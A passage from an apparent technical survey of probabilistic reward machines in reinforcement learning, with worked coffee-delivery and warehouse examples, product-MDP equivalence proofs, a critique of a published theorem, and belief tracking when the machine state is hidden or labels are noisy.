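The right-hand side contains nothing from before step $t$. The environment's transitions were already Markovian, and only the reward depended on history. The probabilities for the machine's next state depend only on its current state and the label, and the label depends only on the latest move. The reward is determined once $y'$ is known. An agent that reaches the corridor with good coffee therefore has the same prospects whether it took three steps or thirty.

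Like position, the machine state is not enough on its own. It does not determine which label comes next, because an agent with good coffee might be one move from the office or on the other side of the building.

The argument requires that $P$ not depend on the machine state. If a full laundry basket slowed the robot down, the environment's transitions would depend on the robot's progress through the task, and the designer would have to include the load in $x$.

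Q-learning therefore works as before, with an estimate $Q(x,y,a)$ for each pair $(x,y)$ and action $a$. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any other reinforcement learning algorithm can likewise learn a policy $\pi(a \mid x,y)$, and that an algorithm guaranteed to find an optimal policy in an ordinary MDP will also find one here. They wrote about deterministic machines, but their reasoning uses only the Markov property, so it also applies to probabilistic machines.

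### A worked example with three cells

A very small version of the coffee task is enough to show the whole calculation. Three cells stand in a row:

The agent can move left or right. A move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Moving into the wall at either end also leaves it in place. The label is $\{c\}$ if the step ends at the coffee machine, $\{o\}$ if it ends at the office and $\{\}$ if it ends in the corridor. The discount factor is 0.9.

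The reward machine is the five-state coffee machine without the state for broken decorations. The coffee is again weak with probability 0.1. The four remaining states are called *none*, *good*, *weak* and *finished* here, and the run stops when the machine reaches *finished*.

Suppose that the agent starts by moving left. The formula for $P'$ gives three possible outcomes:

- (coffee machine, *good*) with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$;
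- (coffee machine, *weak*) with probability $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$;
- (corridor, *none*) with probability $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$, because the failed move produces the empty label.

Three cells and four machine states make 12 pairs, but the agent can reach only seven of them. It starts in the corridor without coffee. From there it can get to the coffee machine, where it receives good or weak coffee, or to the office with none. It can carry either kind of coffee back to the corridor, which adds two more pairs, and delivering the coffee leads to (office, *finished*). The agent cannot, for example, be at the coffee machine in state *none*, because the step that brings it there also gives it coffee. If the run continued after delivery, the agent could walk away from the office, which would raise the number of reachable pairs to nine.

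To find the values, it is easiest to work backwards from the delivery. In the corridor with good coffee, a move right earns 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise changes nothing, so the value satisfies

$$V(\text{corridor}, \textit{good}) = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 \times V(\text{corridor}, \textit{good})$$

The solution is $0.8/0.82 \approx 0.976$. One cell further back, a successful move earns nothing immediately but takes the agent to the corridor:

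$$V(\text{coffee}, \textit{good}) = 0.9\,\bigl[0.8 \times 0.976 + 0.2 \times V(\text{coffee}, \textit{good})\bigr]$$

This gives $0.72 \times 0.976/0.82 \approx 0.857$. If the move right fails, the machine reads $\{c\}$ again, but in *good* it ignores that label, so the agent does not risk a second draw. Weak coffee is worth 0 everywhere. At the start, then,

$$V(\text{corridor}, \textit{none}) = 0.9\,\bigl[0.72 \times 0.857 + 0.08 \times 0 + 0.2 \times V(\text{corridor}, \textit{none})\bigr]$$

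so the value is $0.648 \times 0.857/0.82 \approx 0.677$. These are the values of all seven pairs under the best policy:

| Pair | Best action | Possible next pairs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (corridor, *none*) | left | (coffee, *good*) 0.72; (coffee, *weak*) 0.08; no change 0.2 | 0.677 |
| (office, *none*) | left | (corridor, *none*) 0.8; no change 0.2 | 0.594 |
| (coffee, *good*) | right | (corridor, *good*) 0.8; no change 0.2 | 0.857 |
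| (corridor, *good*) | right | (office, *finished*) 0.8, reward 1; no change 0.2 | 0.976 |
| (coffee, *weak*) | either | no reward possible | 0 |
| (corridor, *weak*) | either | no reward possible | 0 |
| (office, *finished*) | none | the run has stopped | 0 |

Moving right at the start would be worth only $0.9 \times (0.8 \times 0.594 + 0.2 \times 0.677) \approx 0.550$, since the agent would have to come back for the coffee.

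The start value of 0.677 would rise to $0.9 \times 0.9^2 = 0.729$ if moves never failed, because the delivery would come on the third step. If moves could fail but the coffee was always good, it would be $0.677/0.9 \approx 0.752$. Under the labelling convention of Kazemi and colleagues, the machine would read $\{o\}$ only on the step after the agent arrived at the office. The reward would then come one step later, and the start value would fall to $0.9 \times 0.677 \approx 0.609$.

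### The equivalence theorem

The product is useful only if it describes the same task as the original process, in which the reward comes from a history-dependent function $R$. Dohmen and colleagues prove that it does if the machine encodes $R$. For any sequence of actions $a_1 \cdots a_n$, sequence of labels $\ell_1 \cdots \ell_n$ and reward $r$, the probability that the actions produce these labels and that the last reward is $r$ is the same in both processes.

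In the original process, this probability is the product $p \cdot q$, where $p$ is the probability that the actions produce the labels and $q = R(\ell_1 \cdots \ell_n)(r)$ is the probability of the reward given those labels. The product MDP has the same $p$, because the machine reads the labels without affecting the environment's transitions. It remains to show that the machine's last reward is $r$ with probability $q$.

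This follows from the definition of encoding, under which the machine's probability $p_H$ for a whole reward sequence is the product of the factors $R(\ell_1 \cdots \ell_k)(r_k)$. When we sum over all possible values of the earlier rewards $r_1,\ldots,r_{n-1}$, each of their factors sums to 1, leaving only $R(\ell_1 \cdots \ell_n)(r_n)$, which equals $q$ when $r_n = r$.

Dohmen and colleagues then assume that the machine is reward-deterministic, which lets them identify $q$ with the probability of a single edge in the machine. In such a machine, the labels and rewards so far determine the current state $y$, and the last label and reward determine the next state $y'$. The probability of the last reward is therefore $\tau(y,\ell_n,y')$, the factor that the machine contributes to $P'$ on that step.

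The assumption appears in the proof but not in the statement of the theorem, and the authors' coffee machine violates it, as they acknowledge elsewhere. For the labels $\{c\}, \{o\}$ in the three-cell task, the last reward is 1 with probability 0.9, but the edge that gives this reward, from *good* to *finished*, has probability 1. The random draw happens one step earlier, on an edge with reward 0, so no single edge matches $q$ and this step of the proof fails.

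The theorem still holds for this machine. After $\{c\}$, the machine is in *good* with probability 0.9 and in *weak* with probability 0.1, so the last reward is 1 with probability $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$, as required. The same repair works in general. Every path through the environment that produces the labels $\ell_1 \cdots \ell_n$ gives the machine the same input, so one can sum over all the machine's runs separately from the environment's paths:

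$$\Pr\nolimits_{M \times H}(\ell_1 \cdots \ell_n,\ r_1 \cdots r_n \mid a_1 \cdots a_n) = p \cdot p_H(r_1,\ldots,r_n \mid \ell_1,\ldots,\ell_n)$$

Here $M \times H$ is the product of the environment $M$ and the machine $H$. This equation holds for every probabilistic reward machine. Together with the definition of encoding, it implies that the theorem holds without the assumption of reward-determinism, and for the whole reward sequence as well as the last reward.

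Although the theorem is about fixed sequences of actions, the same reasoning covers any policy that depends only on past positions, actions and rewards. Such a policy chooses actions with the same probabilities in both processes, so it has the same expected return in both. The reasoning does not cover policies that depend on the machine state, because the original process has no such state.

### The cost in states

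The product has up to $|X| \times |Y|$ states. The 12-by-9 office gridworld has 108 positions, so combining it with the five-state coffee machine gives at most 540 states. With four actions, a Q-learning agent estimates up to 2,160 values instead of 432.

Some tasks need far larger machines. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a reward that depends on whether some condition was true exactly $k$ steps ago. This task can be specified in one short sentence whatever the value of $k$, but to give the reward at every step, the machine must store whether the condition held at each of the last $k$ steps. That takes $k$ bits of memory and up to $2^k$ machine states. With $k = 10$, there are up to 1,024 machine states, and the 108 positions become as many as 110,592 pairs of position and machine state.

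A larger state space also slows learning. Lin and Zhang note that the regret of a standard algorithm on the product grows at least in proportion to

$$\sqrt{H\,|Y|\,|X|\,|A|\,T}$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode and $T$ is the total number of steps. Five machine states therefore raise this bound by a factor of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ over a machine with one.

Much of this added difficulty comes from learning the same thing several times. In the three-cell task, a move left succeeds with probability 0.8 whether the agent has good coffee, weak coffee or none, but an algorithm that treats the pairs as unrelated states has to estimate this probability separately in each case. Bourel and colleagues, who criticise standard algorithms for ignoring this structure, design algorithms that share environment data across machine states, as do Lin and Zhang.

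Dropping unreachable pairs is a simpler way to shrink the product. The agent has probability 0 of entering such a pair under any policy, so the pair's value doesn't affect the value of the starting pair. One can find the reachable pairs by starting from $(x_I,y_I)$ and repeatedly adding every pair that some action leads to with positive probability, until no new ones appear. Kazemi and colleagues assume that the product contains only these pairs, and *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* defines policies only on them. The set of reachable pairs depends on the starting position and the floor plan. If the agent in the three-cell task could also start at the coffee machine, the pair (coffee, *none*) would be reachable.

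Planners have used this saving since before reward machines existed. Thiébaux and colleagues embed the construction in a forward search, which creates each state only when it reaches it and may finish after visiting a small fraction of the reachable states. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, build the automaton forward in the same way and can then minimise it by merging states whose differences are irrelevant. In the three-cell task, for example, the agent can earn no more reward from either of the *weak* pairs or from (office, *finished*), so a planner that needs only the values can replace all three with one dead end, which reduces seven states to five.

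A learning agent does not have to construct the product. Abate, Almulla and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models*, point out that the product's transitions can happen in the background as the agent explores. The program steps the environment, passes the label to the machine and stores Q-values only for the pairs that come up. The algorithm of Dohmen and colleagues works this way and does not need $P$ or $\tau$ in advance.

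The product may also have states that can't be reached from one another, even when every state of the environment can be reached from every other. In the three-cell task, the agent can walk between any two cells as often as it likes, but once it has coffee it can never get back to *none*. Kazemi and colleagues show that this problem can arise. It matters for the agents they study, which learn over one uninterrupted run using algorithms whose guarantees require every state to be reachable from every other. Bourel and colleagues restrict their analysis to products that meet this requirement. The problem doesn't arise in the three-cell task if the agent returns to the start after each delivery.

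### From the product back to the original environment

A policy on the product chooses its action based on the current pair $(x,y)$. In the original environment, which has only the states $x$, the same behaviour is a policy with finite memory. Such a policy has a finite set of memory values with a starting value, a rule that updates the memory after each step, and a rule that chooses an action based on the current state and the memory. Here the memory values are the machine states, and the starting value is $y_I$.

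For a deterministic machine, the agent updates its memory using the machine's transition function, moving from $y$ to $\tau(y,\ell)$ when it reads label $\ell$. The memory therefore depends only on the labels so far. Thiébaux and colleagues prove that a policy for the expanded MDP has the same value when translated back to the original process in this way. Abate and colleagues add that with a deterministic automaton the trajectories of the two processes match one to one, so the product gives the agent no new policies.

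The definition of equivalence that Thiébaux and colleagues use requires each move in the environment to correspond to exactly one move in the expanded MDP, with the same probability. A probabilistic machine violates this requirement. In the three-cell task, the move from the corridor to the coffee machine has probability 0.8, but it corresponds to two moves in the product, with probabilities 0.72 and 0.08. Both moves have the same labels, so the agent cannot tell from labels alone which state the machine entered and needs other evidence to update its memory.

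If the machine is reward-deterministic, the rewards provide this evidence. After reading $\ell$ and receiving $r$, the agent moves its memory from $y$ to the only state $y'$ for which

$$\tau(y,\ell,y') > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \varrho(y,\ell,y') = r$$

The result is an ordinary finite-memory policy that uses labels and rewards. With other machines, the agent must either observe the machine state, as Bourel and colleagues assume, or work with a probability for each state the machine might be in.

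How much an agent gains from seeing the machine state depends on the task. In the three-cell example, an agent that could not tell good coffee from weak would lose nothing, because it can do nothing about weak coffee and may as well deliver it. If a second visit could replace weak coffee, an agent that saw the machine state could go back only when the coffee was weak, and would do better than one that had to guess.

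An agent that knows the machine state needs no other memory to act optimally. An ordinary finite MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy that depends only on the current state. The product is such an MDP, so $|Y|$ memory values are enough for a policy that is optimal even among policies that remember the entire history. Kazemi and colleagues state this result for both discounted and average reward. Fewer values are often enough. In the three-cell task, an optimal agent goes left until it has coffee of either kind and then goes right until it reaches the office, so it needs to remember only whether it has been to the coffee machine.

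## When a deterministic machine can replace a probabilistic one

In the three-cell coffee task, the optimal agent acts the same way whether its coffee is good or weak. The machine's random draw changes the agent's reward but not its best actions, so a deterministic machine might work just as well. A designer could use a deterministic machine that gives the average reward, move the random draw into the environment, or look for a larger deterministic machine that reads the same labels.

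### Paying the average

Suppose a deterministic machine has the states *none*, *carrying* and *finished* and gives a reward of 0.9 for every delivery. In the three-cell task, the value is then $0.72/0.82 \approx 0.878$ in the corridor with coffee, $0.72 \times 0.878/0.82 \approx 0.771$ at the coffee machine, and $0.72 \times 0.771/0.82 \approx 0.677$ at the start. The start value and the best route are the same as with the probabilistic machine, and the number of reachable pairs falls from seven to five.

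This works because expected return depends only on expected rewards. Write $\bar r(\ell_1 \cdots \ell_k)$ for the average reward at step $k$ after the labels $\ell_1 \cdots \ell_k$. For any policy that chooses actions from past positions and actions alone,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] = \sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^{k-1} \sum_{\ell_1 \cdots \ell_k} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\ell_1 \cdots \ell_k)\,\bar r(\ell_1 \cdots \ell_k)$$

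Two machines with the same $\bar r$ therefore give every such policy the same expected return. Similarly, Corazza and colleagues prove that two machines with noisy rewards and deterministic transitions have the same optimal policies if their expected rewards are equal after every label sequence.

An agent that sees the state of a probabilistic machine can choose from more policies because it can react to the result of a draw. Averaging does not disadvantage the agent only if the result never changes its best action. The coffee task meets this condition, so the averaged machine is probably the better specification there for an agent that maximises expected return, because it is smaller and removes noise from the rewards.

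Averaging the rewards can change the best choice for an agent that cares about risk. Suppose the office also accepts tea, which always earns 0.85 and takes just as long to deliver. An agent that maximises expected reward prefers coffee under either machine. But an agent that maximises the reward it can count on with 95% probability should bring tea under the probabilistic machine, because one coffee delivery in ten earns 0. Under the averaged machine, the same agent brings coffee, because every coffee delivery earns 0.9.

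Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the same simplification in ordinary MDPs. In one of their examples, a shop that can stock two units orders two when its shelves are empty. Depending on demand, it earns 8, 0 or −8, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The average is 0, so the simplified model treats this risky order as one that always earns 0.

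Their remedy is to record the latest transition and its reward in the state, which preserves the whole distribution of returns for any given policy. But an MDP with $|X|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $|\Gamma|$ possible rewards may then need $|X|^2|A||\Gamma| + |X|$ states. For the 540-state product of the coffee task, that is more than 2.3 million, though most of those combinations can never occur.

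Averaging also fails when the result of a draw should change the agent's next action. In Lin and Zhang's warehouse task, the item is not ready 20% of the time, and the robot should leave the pickup point as soon as it has the item. A deterministic machine that reads only the labels cannot record whether the item was ready and can at most count the steps spent waiting.

Suppose that the robot makes a single trip, that each step at the pickup point brings a fresh draw, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. To compare waiting rules, multiply the chance of leaving with the item by the discount for the extra steps:

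| Rule at the pickup point | Relative value |
|---|---|
| Leave after one step | $0.8$ |
| Leave after two steps | $0.96 \times 0.9 = 0.864$ |
| Leave after three steps | $0.992 \times 0.81 \approx 0.804$ |
| Leave once the item is ready | $0.8/(1 - 0.2 \times 0.9) \approx 0.976$ |

The best fixed wait loses about 11% of the value the robot could get by reacting. The washing machine in Bourel and colleagues' laundry task poses the same problem, because when an attempt fails, the agent should try again before it carries the basket back.

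No finite deterministic machine can match even the average rewards exactly here, because the first delivery attempt after $k$ steps at the pickup point earns $0.9\,(1 - 0.2^k)$ on average, which differs for every $k$. However, a machine that stops counting at three steps is never off by more than 0.0072 on that attempt.

### Moving the coin into the environment

The other way to remove chance from the machine is to move it into the labels, by splitting each draw of $y'$ from $\tau(y,\ell,\cdot)$ into a random number and a fixed rule for using it.

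A number $z$, drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, can determine the machine's next state. For each machine state $y$ and label $\ell$, we divide the interval among the possible next states, giving each a piece whose length equals its probability. The machine moves to the state whose piece contains $z$. Levin and Peres, in *Markov Chains and Mixing Times*, call such a rule a random mapping representation, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Discrete Agent-Based Models* (2014) cites the standard result that every Markov chain has one.

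The exact value of $z$ does not matter, only where it falls relative to the cut points. If $k(y,\ell)$ is the number of possible next states, the cut points for all states and labels together divide the interval into $K$ pieces, where

$$K \le 1 + \sum_{y,\ell} \bigl(k(y,\ell) - 1\bigr)$$

Call a piece $u$, its length $\omega(u)$, and the resulting next state $f(y,\ell,u)$. By construction,

$$\sum_{u \,:\, f(y,\ell,u) = y'} \omega(u) = \tau(y,\ell,y')$$

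The coffee machine has one cut point, at 0.9, so $K = 2$. The warehouse has two, at 0.8 for the item and 0.9 for the delivery point, so $K = 3$:

| Piece | Probability | Item | Delivery point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.8 | 0.8 | ready | free |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.1 | not ready | free |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.1 | not ready | occupied |

The two events are correlated in this table, but this does no harm because the robot is never at both places in one step. The machine therefore uses each draw for at most one of the two events.

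A label is a function of a transition, so the environment's state has to record $u$. The new environment has states $(x,u)$ and draws a fresh $u'$ at every step:

$$\hat P\bigl((x,u),a,(x',u')\bigr) = P(x,a,x')\,\omega(u')$$

Its label is $L(x,a,x') \cup C(u')$, where $C(u')$ is a combination of new propositions that identifies the piece. With $K$ pieces, $\lceil \log_2 K \rceil$ new propositions are enough. In the coffee task, the single proposition "the coffee machine is malfunctioning" is enough.

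The deterministic machine keeps the state set $Y$. When it reads $\ell \cup C(u)$ in state $y$, it moves to $f(y,\ell,u)$ and pays what the original machine pays for that move. To check the result, add up the probabilities of all the pieces that lead from $(x,y)$ to $(x',y')$:

$$P(x,a,x') \sum_{u' \,:\, f(y,L(x,a,x'),u') = y'} \omega(u') = P(x,a,x')\,\tau\bigl(y,L(x,a,x'),y'\bigr)$$

This is the transition probability of the original product MDP, and the rewards on each transition are also the same, so the replacement is exact. It keeps the full distribution of rewards, so it suits a risk-sensitive agent, and the warehouse robot can still tell from the machine state whether it has the item.

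The replacement requires up to $K$ times as many environment states and $K$ times as many labels. The office gridworld goes from 108 states to 216, and the warehouse, a 4-by-4 grid, from 16 to 48. If labels depend only on the cell the agent enters, only the cells where a draw matters need copies, which avoids much of this increase. With one coffee machine, the office gridworld then needs one extra cell, for 109 in total, and the warehouse needs two, for 18. Since the next draw does not depend on the last one, a learner can also ignore $u$ when it stores its Q-values, which brings the coffee task back to 540 pairs.

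The less obvious drawback is that the task specification is no longer separate from the environment. To raise the failure rate from 10% to 20%, the designer has to change the environment's transition probabilities. A learner that knows the machine but not the environment would now have to estimate that rate from experience.

Whether the construction is a good idea depends on where the random proposition comes from. If the coffee machine has an error light that the robot's sensors can read, a deterministic reward machine that uses it is the better specification, and nobody needs to know how often the light comes on. If there is no such signal, the program that computes the labels has to draw $u$ itself, and that program and the deterministic machine together amount to a probabilistic machine.

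### Keeping the labels as they are

Dohmen and colleagues consider a replacement that keeps the labels unchanged. They state in Theorem 3 that, for an environment with $m$ states and a reward-deterministic probabilistic machine with $n$ states, there are an environment with $mn$ states and a deterministic machine with $O(2^n)$ states whose product is equivalent to the original product. In their introduction, they describe the result as showing that "an exponential blowup in size is required" to move the probabilities into the environment and use a deterministic machine.

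Even taken at face value, the theorem establishes only that a deterministic machine of a certain size exists, and a much smaller one might also work. Showing that the blow-up is required would take a family of tasks for which every deterministic machine is exponentially large, and the paper does not give one.

The proof also has a more basic problem. The new environment is the product of the old environment and the probabilistic machine, and it keeps the old environment's labels. The deterministic machine comes from the subset construction, the standard method for making a nondeterministic automaton deterministic. Each state of this machine is a set of pairs, each containing a state the probabilistic machine could be in and the reward it has just given. On each label, the deterministic machine moves to the set of all pairs that could come next.

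The four-state coffee machine is reward-deterministic, so the theorem should cover it. Call its final states *accepted*, with reward 1, and *rejected*, with reward 0. On the labels $\{c\}, \{o\}$, the subset construction runs as follows:

| Label read | Set of possible pairs |
|---|---|
| none yet | (*none*, 0) |
| $\{c\}$ | (*carrying*, 0) |
| $\{o\}$ | (*accepted*, 1) and (*rejected*, 0) |

The new machine must output a single reward. The proof defines that reward only when every pair in the set has the same reward, but here one pair has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. The printed transition rule doesn't resolve this. Taken literally, it gives probability 1 to the move into the full set and also to the moves into each pair alone, so the machine is not deterministic.

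No alternative construction can make the theorem true, because equivalence, as Dohmen and colleagues define it, requires the two products to give each reward the same probability for every sequence of actions and labels. A deterministic machine gives one fixed reward for the labels $\{c\}, \{o\}$, regardless of its number of states or the environment, so it cannot match the coffee task's random reward. Corazza and colleagues face the same problem when they try to infer machines from runs that have the same labels but different rewards.

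The conflict in the coffee task arises whenever a reward-deterministic machine makes a draw with two possible results, because the two results lead to different rewards. Reward-determinism therefore guarantees the failure, although Dohmen and colleagues cite it as the property that makes their construction safe. The theorem holds only when the machine never makes such a draw on any label sequence the environment can produce, and a machine like that is already deterministic in practice, with $n$ states.

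The construction with $mn$ environment states still works. Its states include the original machine's state, so a single transition determines each reward. If the labels can also indicate the reward, for instance through a proposition "the office accepted the coffee", a deterministic machine with one state can output it. For the four-state coffee machine, this takes $108 \times 4 = 432$ environment states. The coin construction instead keeps all $n$ machine states and adds only a few cells. Neither construction grows exponentially in $n$, so the claim that a blow-up is required is wrong when the labels can include the result of the draw.

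There is a genuine lower bound nearby, but it concerns averages. Fijalkow (2019), in *Lower bounds for the state complexity of probabilistic languages*, describes a two-state probabilistic automaton that Michael Rabin published in 1963. It reads a string of bits and ends in its accepting state with probability

$$\frac{a_1}{2^n} + \frac{a_2}{2^{n-1}} + \cdots + \frac{a_n}{2}$$

where $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ are the bits and $n$ is now the length of the string. A 0 halves the probability of being in the accepting state, and a 1 halves it and adds one half.

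This automaton becomes a reward machine if we add a label "submit" that gives a reward of 1 in the accepting state and 0 in the other. After $n$ bits, the average reward for submitting is one of $2^n$ different numbers. A deterministic machine that reads the same labels and gives the average reward must be in a different state for each number, so it needs at least 1,024 states for strings of ten bits, and no finite deterministic machine works for strings of every length. The size of the deterministic replacement therefore depends on how long the task runs. It can't be bounded in terms of the number of states being replaced, because the probabilistic machine always has two.

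## What happens when the agent cannot see the machine's state

A policy on the product MDP chooses actions based on the pair $(x,y)$, so the agent has to know $y$. With a deterministic machine and correct labels, the agent can track $y$ by running its own copy of the machine on the labels. This fails with a probabilistic machine, because the copy would make its own random draws and could end up in a different state.

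If the machine is a program that computes rewards during training, it can report its state after every step. Bourel and colleagues assume that the agent observes $y$ throughout, although it does not know the probabilities in $\tau$. They note that this makes reward machines easier to learn than regular decision processes, a related model in which the agent cannot observe the automaton's state. But a draw may also stand for an event in the world, such as a real coffee machine making weak coffee, and then there may be nothing that can report the result.

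An agent that cannot see the machine's state faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP where the agent receives observations that depend on the state but may not reveal it. Here the full state is $(x,y)$. The agent observes $x$, the label and the reward, but not the machine's state $y$.

### Keeping a belief over machine states

The agent can keep a belief, which gives the probability of each machine state in light of everything observed so far. Write it as a row vector $b$ that starts with a 1 for $y_I$ and 0 elsewhere. When the agent reads label $\ell$ and receives reward $r$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

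$$b' = \frac{b\,\mathbf{H}(\ell,r)}{b\,\mathbf{H}(\ell,r)\,\mathbf{1}}$$

Dohmen and colleagues use these matrices to compute the probability of a reward sequence. The numerator keeps only the moves that would have given a reward of exactly $r$, and the denominator is the probability of receiving $r$, so the new entries sum to 1. The environment's transition function $P$ does not appear because it does not depend on the machine state, so the agent's new position gives no information about $y$ beyond what the label gives.

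Suppose that the warehouse robot spends one step at the pickup point, where the item is ready with probability 0.8, and then makes a delivery attempt that earns 0. If it has the item, an attempt fails with probability 0.1. If it has no item, the attempt always fails. The probability that it has the item is now

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 1} \approx 0.29$$

so the robot is probably waiting at the delivery point with nothing to deliver. If it had spent two steps at the pickup point, the same calculation would start from 0.96 and give about 0.71.

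The next belief depends only on the current belief, the label and the reward, so the pairs $(x,b)$ are the states of an ordinary MDP. An agent that knows $(x,b)$ needs no other memory to act as well as its observations allow. The difficulty is that there may be infinitely many beliefs, even when the machine has only a few states.

### When the rewards reveal the state

With some machines, the belief never spreads over more than one state. Dohmen and colleagues call a machine reward-deterministic if, for every state $y$, label $\ell$ and pair of different next states $y_1$ and $y_2$,

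$$\tau(y,\ell,y_1) > 0 \ \text{ and }\ \tau(y,\ell,y_2) > 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varrho(y,\ell,y_1) \ne \varrho(y,\ell,y_2)$$

The formula allows several possible rewards, as long as each one identifies the next state. This differs from the paper's description of the property, which is that the state and label determine the reward.

Every row of the matrix $\mathbf{H}(\ell,r)$ then has at most one non-zero entry. If the agent is certain of the current state, only one row matters, and the update puts all the probability on one next state. The agent knows that it starts in $y_I$, so it stays certain at every step. This requires the agent to know the machine and to receive every reward as it happens. If the rewards stop after training, the agent becomes uncertain of the state at the next random draw.

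The original coffee machine fails the condition because the row for $y_0$ in $\mathbf{H}(\{c\},0)$ has two non-zero entries, 0.9 and 0.1. The agent's belief then stays split between two states until the delivery. The equivalent four-state machine makes its random draw at the office and meets the condition, so the agent always knows the machine's state.

That agent knows no more about its coffee, because the state *carrying* in the four-state machine corresponds to the belief "good with probability 0.9, weak with probability 0.1" in the original. In general, one can make a machine reward-deterministic by turning each belief the agent could reach into a state, with a separate copy for each reward that leads to it. The new machine gives every reward sequence the same probability as the old one, but it is finite only if the agent can reach finitely many beliefs.

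### A coffee machine that replaces weak coffee

In the three-cell task, an agent loses nothing by not seeing whether its coffee is weak, because it cannot improve the coffee. Now suppose that moves always succeed and that the agent can replace weak coffee by staying at the coffee machine for another step, which it does by moving left into the wall. The new coffee again has a 0.9 chance of being good. The discount factor is still 0.9.

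Consider first an agent that sees the machine state. In the corridor with good coffee, the next move earns 1, so the value is 1, and at the coffee machine with good coffee it is 0.9. With weak coffee, the agent should stay for another draw:

$$V(\text{coffee}, \textit{weak}) = 0.9\,\bigl[0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times V(\text{coffee}, \textit{weak})\bigr]$$

The solution is $0.729/0.91 \approx 0.801$. The first move from the corridor has the same possible results with the same probabilities, so the start value is also about 0.801.

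An agent that cannot see the machine's state receives only rewards of 0 before the delivery, so it gets no information about the state along the way. It can choose only $n$, the number of steps that end at the coffee machine. Its coffee is then good with probability $1 - 0.1^n$, and it makes the delivery on step $n+2$, so the value is $0.9^{\,n+1}(1 - 0.1^n)$.

| Steps at the coffee machine | Chance of good coffee | Start value |
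|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.722 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.655 |

The best choice is to leave at once, for a value of 0.729, which is 91% of what the agent that sees the state gets. The extra step reduces the reward by 10% through discounting, and it helps only in the one case in ten where the coffee is weak. The agent that sees the state takes the extra step only in those cases.

If the agent believes that its coffee is good with probability $b$, leaving is worth $0.9b$, and staying one more step before leaving is worth $0.81\,(0.9 + 0.1b)$. Staying is better when $b$ is below about 0.89. The agent arrives with $b = 0.9$, so leaving immediately is slightly better. If the coffee machine failed 20% of the time instead, staying one extra step would raise the start value from 0.648 to 0.700. An agent that could see the state would get 0.790.

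This task also has no finite reward-deterministic machine. The chance of good coffee changes with every step, so such a machine would need a different state for each $n$, as a deterministic machine would in the warehouse task. Dohmen and colleagues state that their learning algorithm always returns a reward-deterministic machine, even when the true one is not. For this task, the algorithm could return only an approximation, although a machine that stops counting at three steps would be off by less than 0.001.

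### When the labels are wrong

So far, the agent has always had correct labels. If labels can be wrong, the agent may lose track of a deterministic machine's state too. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats this problem as a POMDP in which the agent sees $x$ but not the correct label. In the paper's running example, a robot on a grid must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell which cells contain gold. The robot has a model that gives each possible label $\ell$ a probability $q(\ell)$ at each step.

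One way to use the model is thresholding, where the agent takes each proposition as true if its probability is at least 0.5 and runs the machine on the result. Another is independent belief updating, which weights every possible label by its probability:

$$b'(y') = \sum_{\ell} q(\ell) \sum_{y \,:\, \tau(y,\ell) = y'} b(y)$$

For a probabilistic machine, the inner sum would run over all $y$ and weight each $b(y)$ by $\tau(y,\ell,y')$.

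Independent updating treats uncertainty about each label as a fresh random draw. That would be right for the coffee machine above, where a second draw raises the chance of good coffee from 0.9 to 0.99. But a cell in the mine either contains gold or does not, so if the model gives a cell a 0.3 chance of gold, the robot's belief that it has gold should be 0.3 however often it digs there. Under independent updating, the belief rises to 0.51 after two digs and to $1 - 0.7^k$ after $k$ digs.

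Li and colleagues tested both methods with models whose error size they could adjust, and subtracted 0.05 from the robot's reward for each move to discourage it from digging everywhere. Over eight runs per setting, thresholding worked well while the errors were small but failed once an error pushed any cell to the wrong side of 0.5. Independent updating did poorly overall because the robot kept digging in the same cell. A version that counted each cell only once was much more robust, but it needs a list of cells, so it is hard to apply to camera images or continuous positions.

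For those settings, a recurrent neural network was trained to predict the machine state from the whole history. Such a network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory. It can learn that two observations concern the same fact and so avoid counting them as separate evidence.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) develop this approach further in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. They prove that the choice of label model does not affect the best achievable policy, because the model's output is a function of a history that the agent already has. A better model only makes that policy easier to learn. They also prove that if the agent fully observes the environment, seeing the correct labels would not improve the best policy either, because the label is a fixed function of $x$, $a$ and $x'$ that a policy can learn.

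An agent that has correct labels and knows its position exactly can in principle work out the state of a deterministic machine, but not that of a probabilistic one. The agent in the coffee example has both kinds of information and still loses 9% of the value.

The 2024 experiments covered the mine and three harder environments:

- In Traffic Light, the agent drives through an intersection to fetch a package and receives a delayed penalty for running a red light. Its camera only faces forward.
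- In Kitchen, the agent must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house, but it cannot see which ones need doing until it enters the kitchen.
- In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car must touch the pillar whose colour matches a written name, out of 18 possible colours.

For these three environments, Li and colleagues trained the label models and the state predictor on 2,000 episodes from a random policy, with the correct labels and machine states attached. The episodes totalled 103,000 steps in Traffic Light, 397,000 in Kitchen and 3.7 million in Colour Matching. On average over eight runs, agents that used the state predictor did about as well in every environment as agents with the correct labels. Agents with a general-purpose memory and no access to the machine made little progress.

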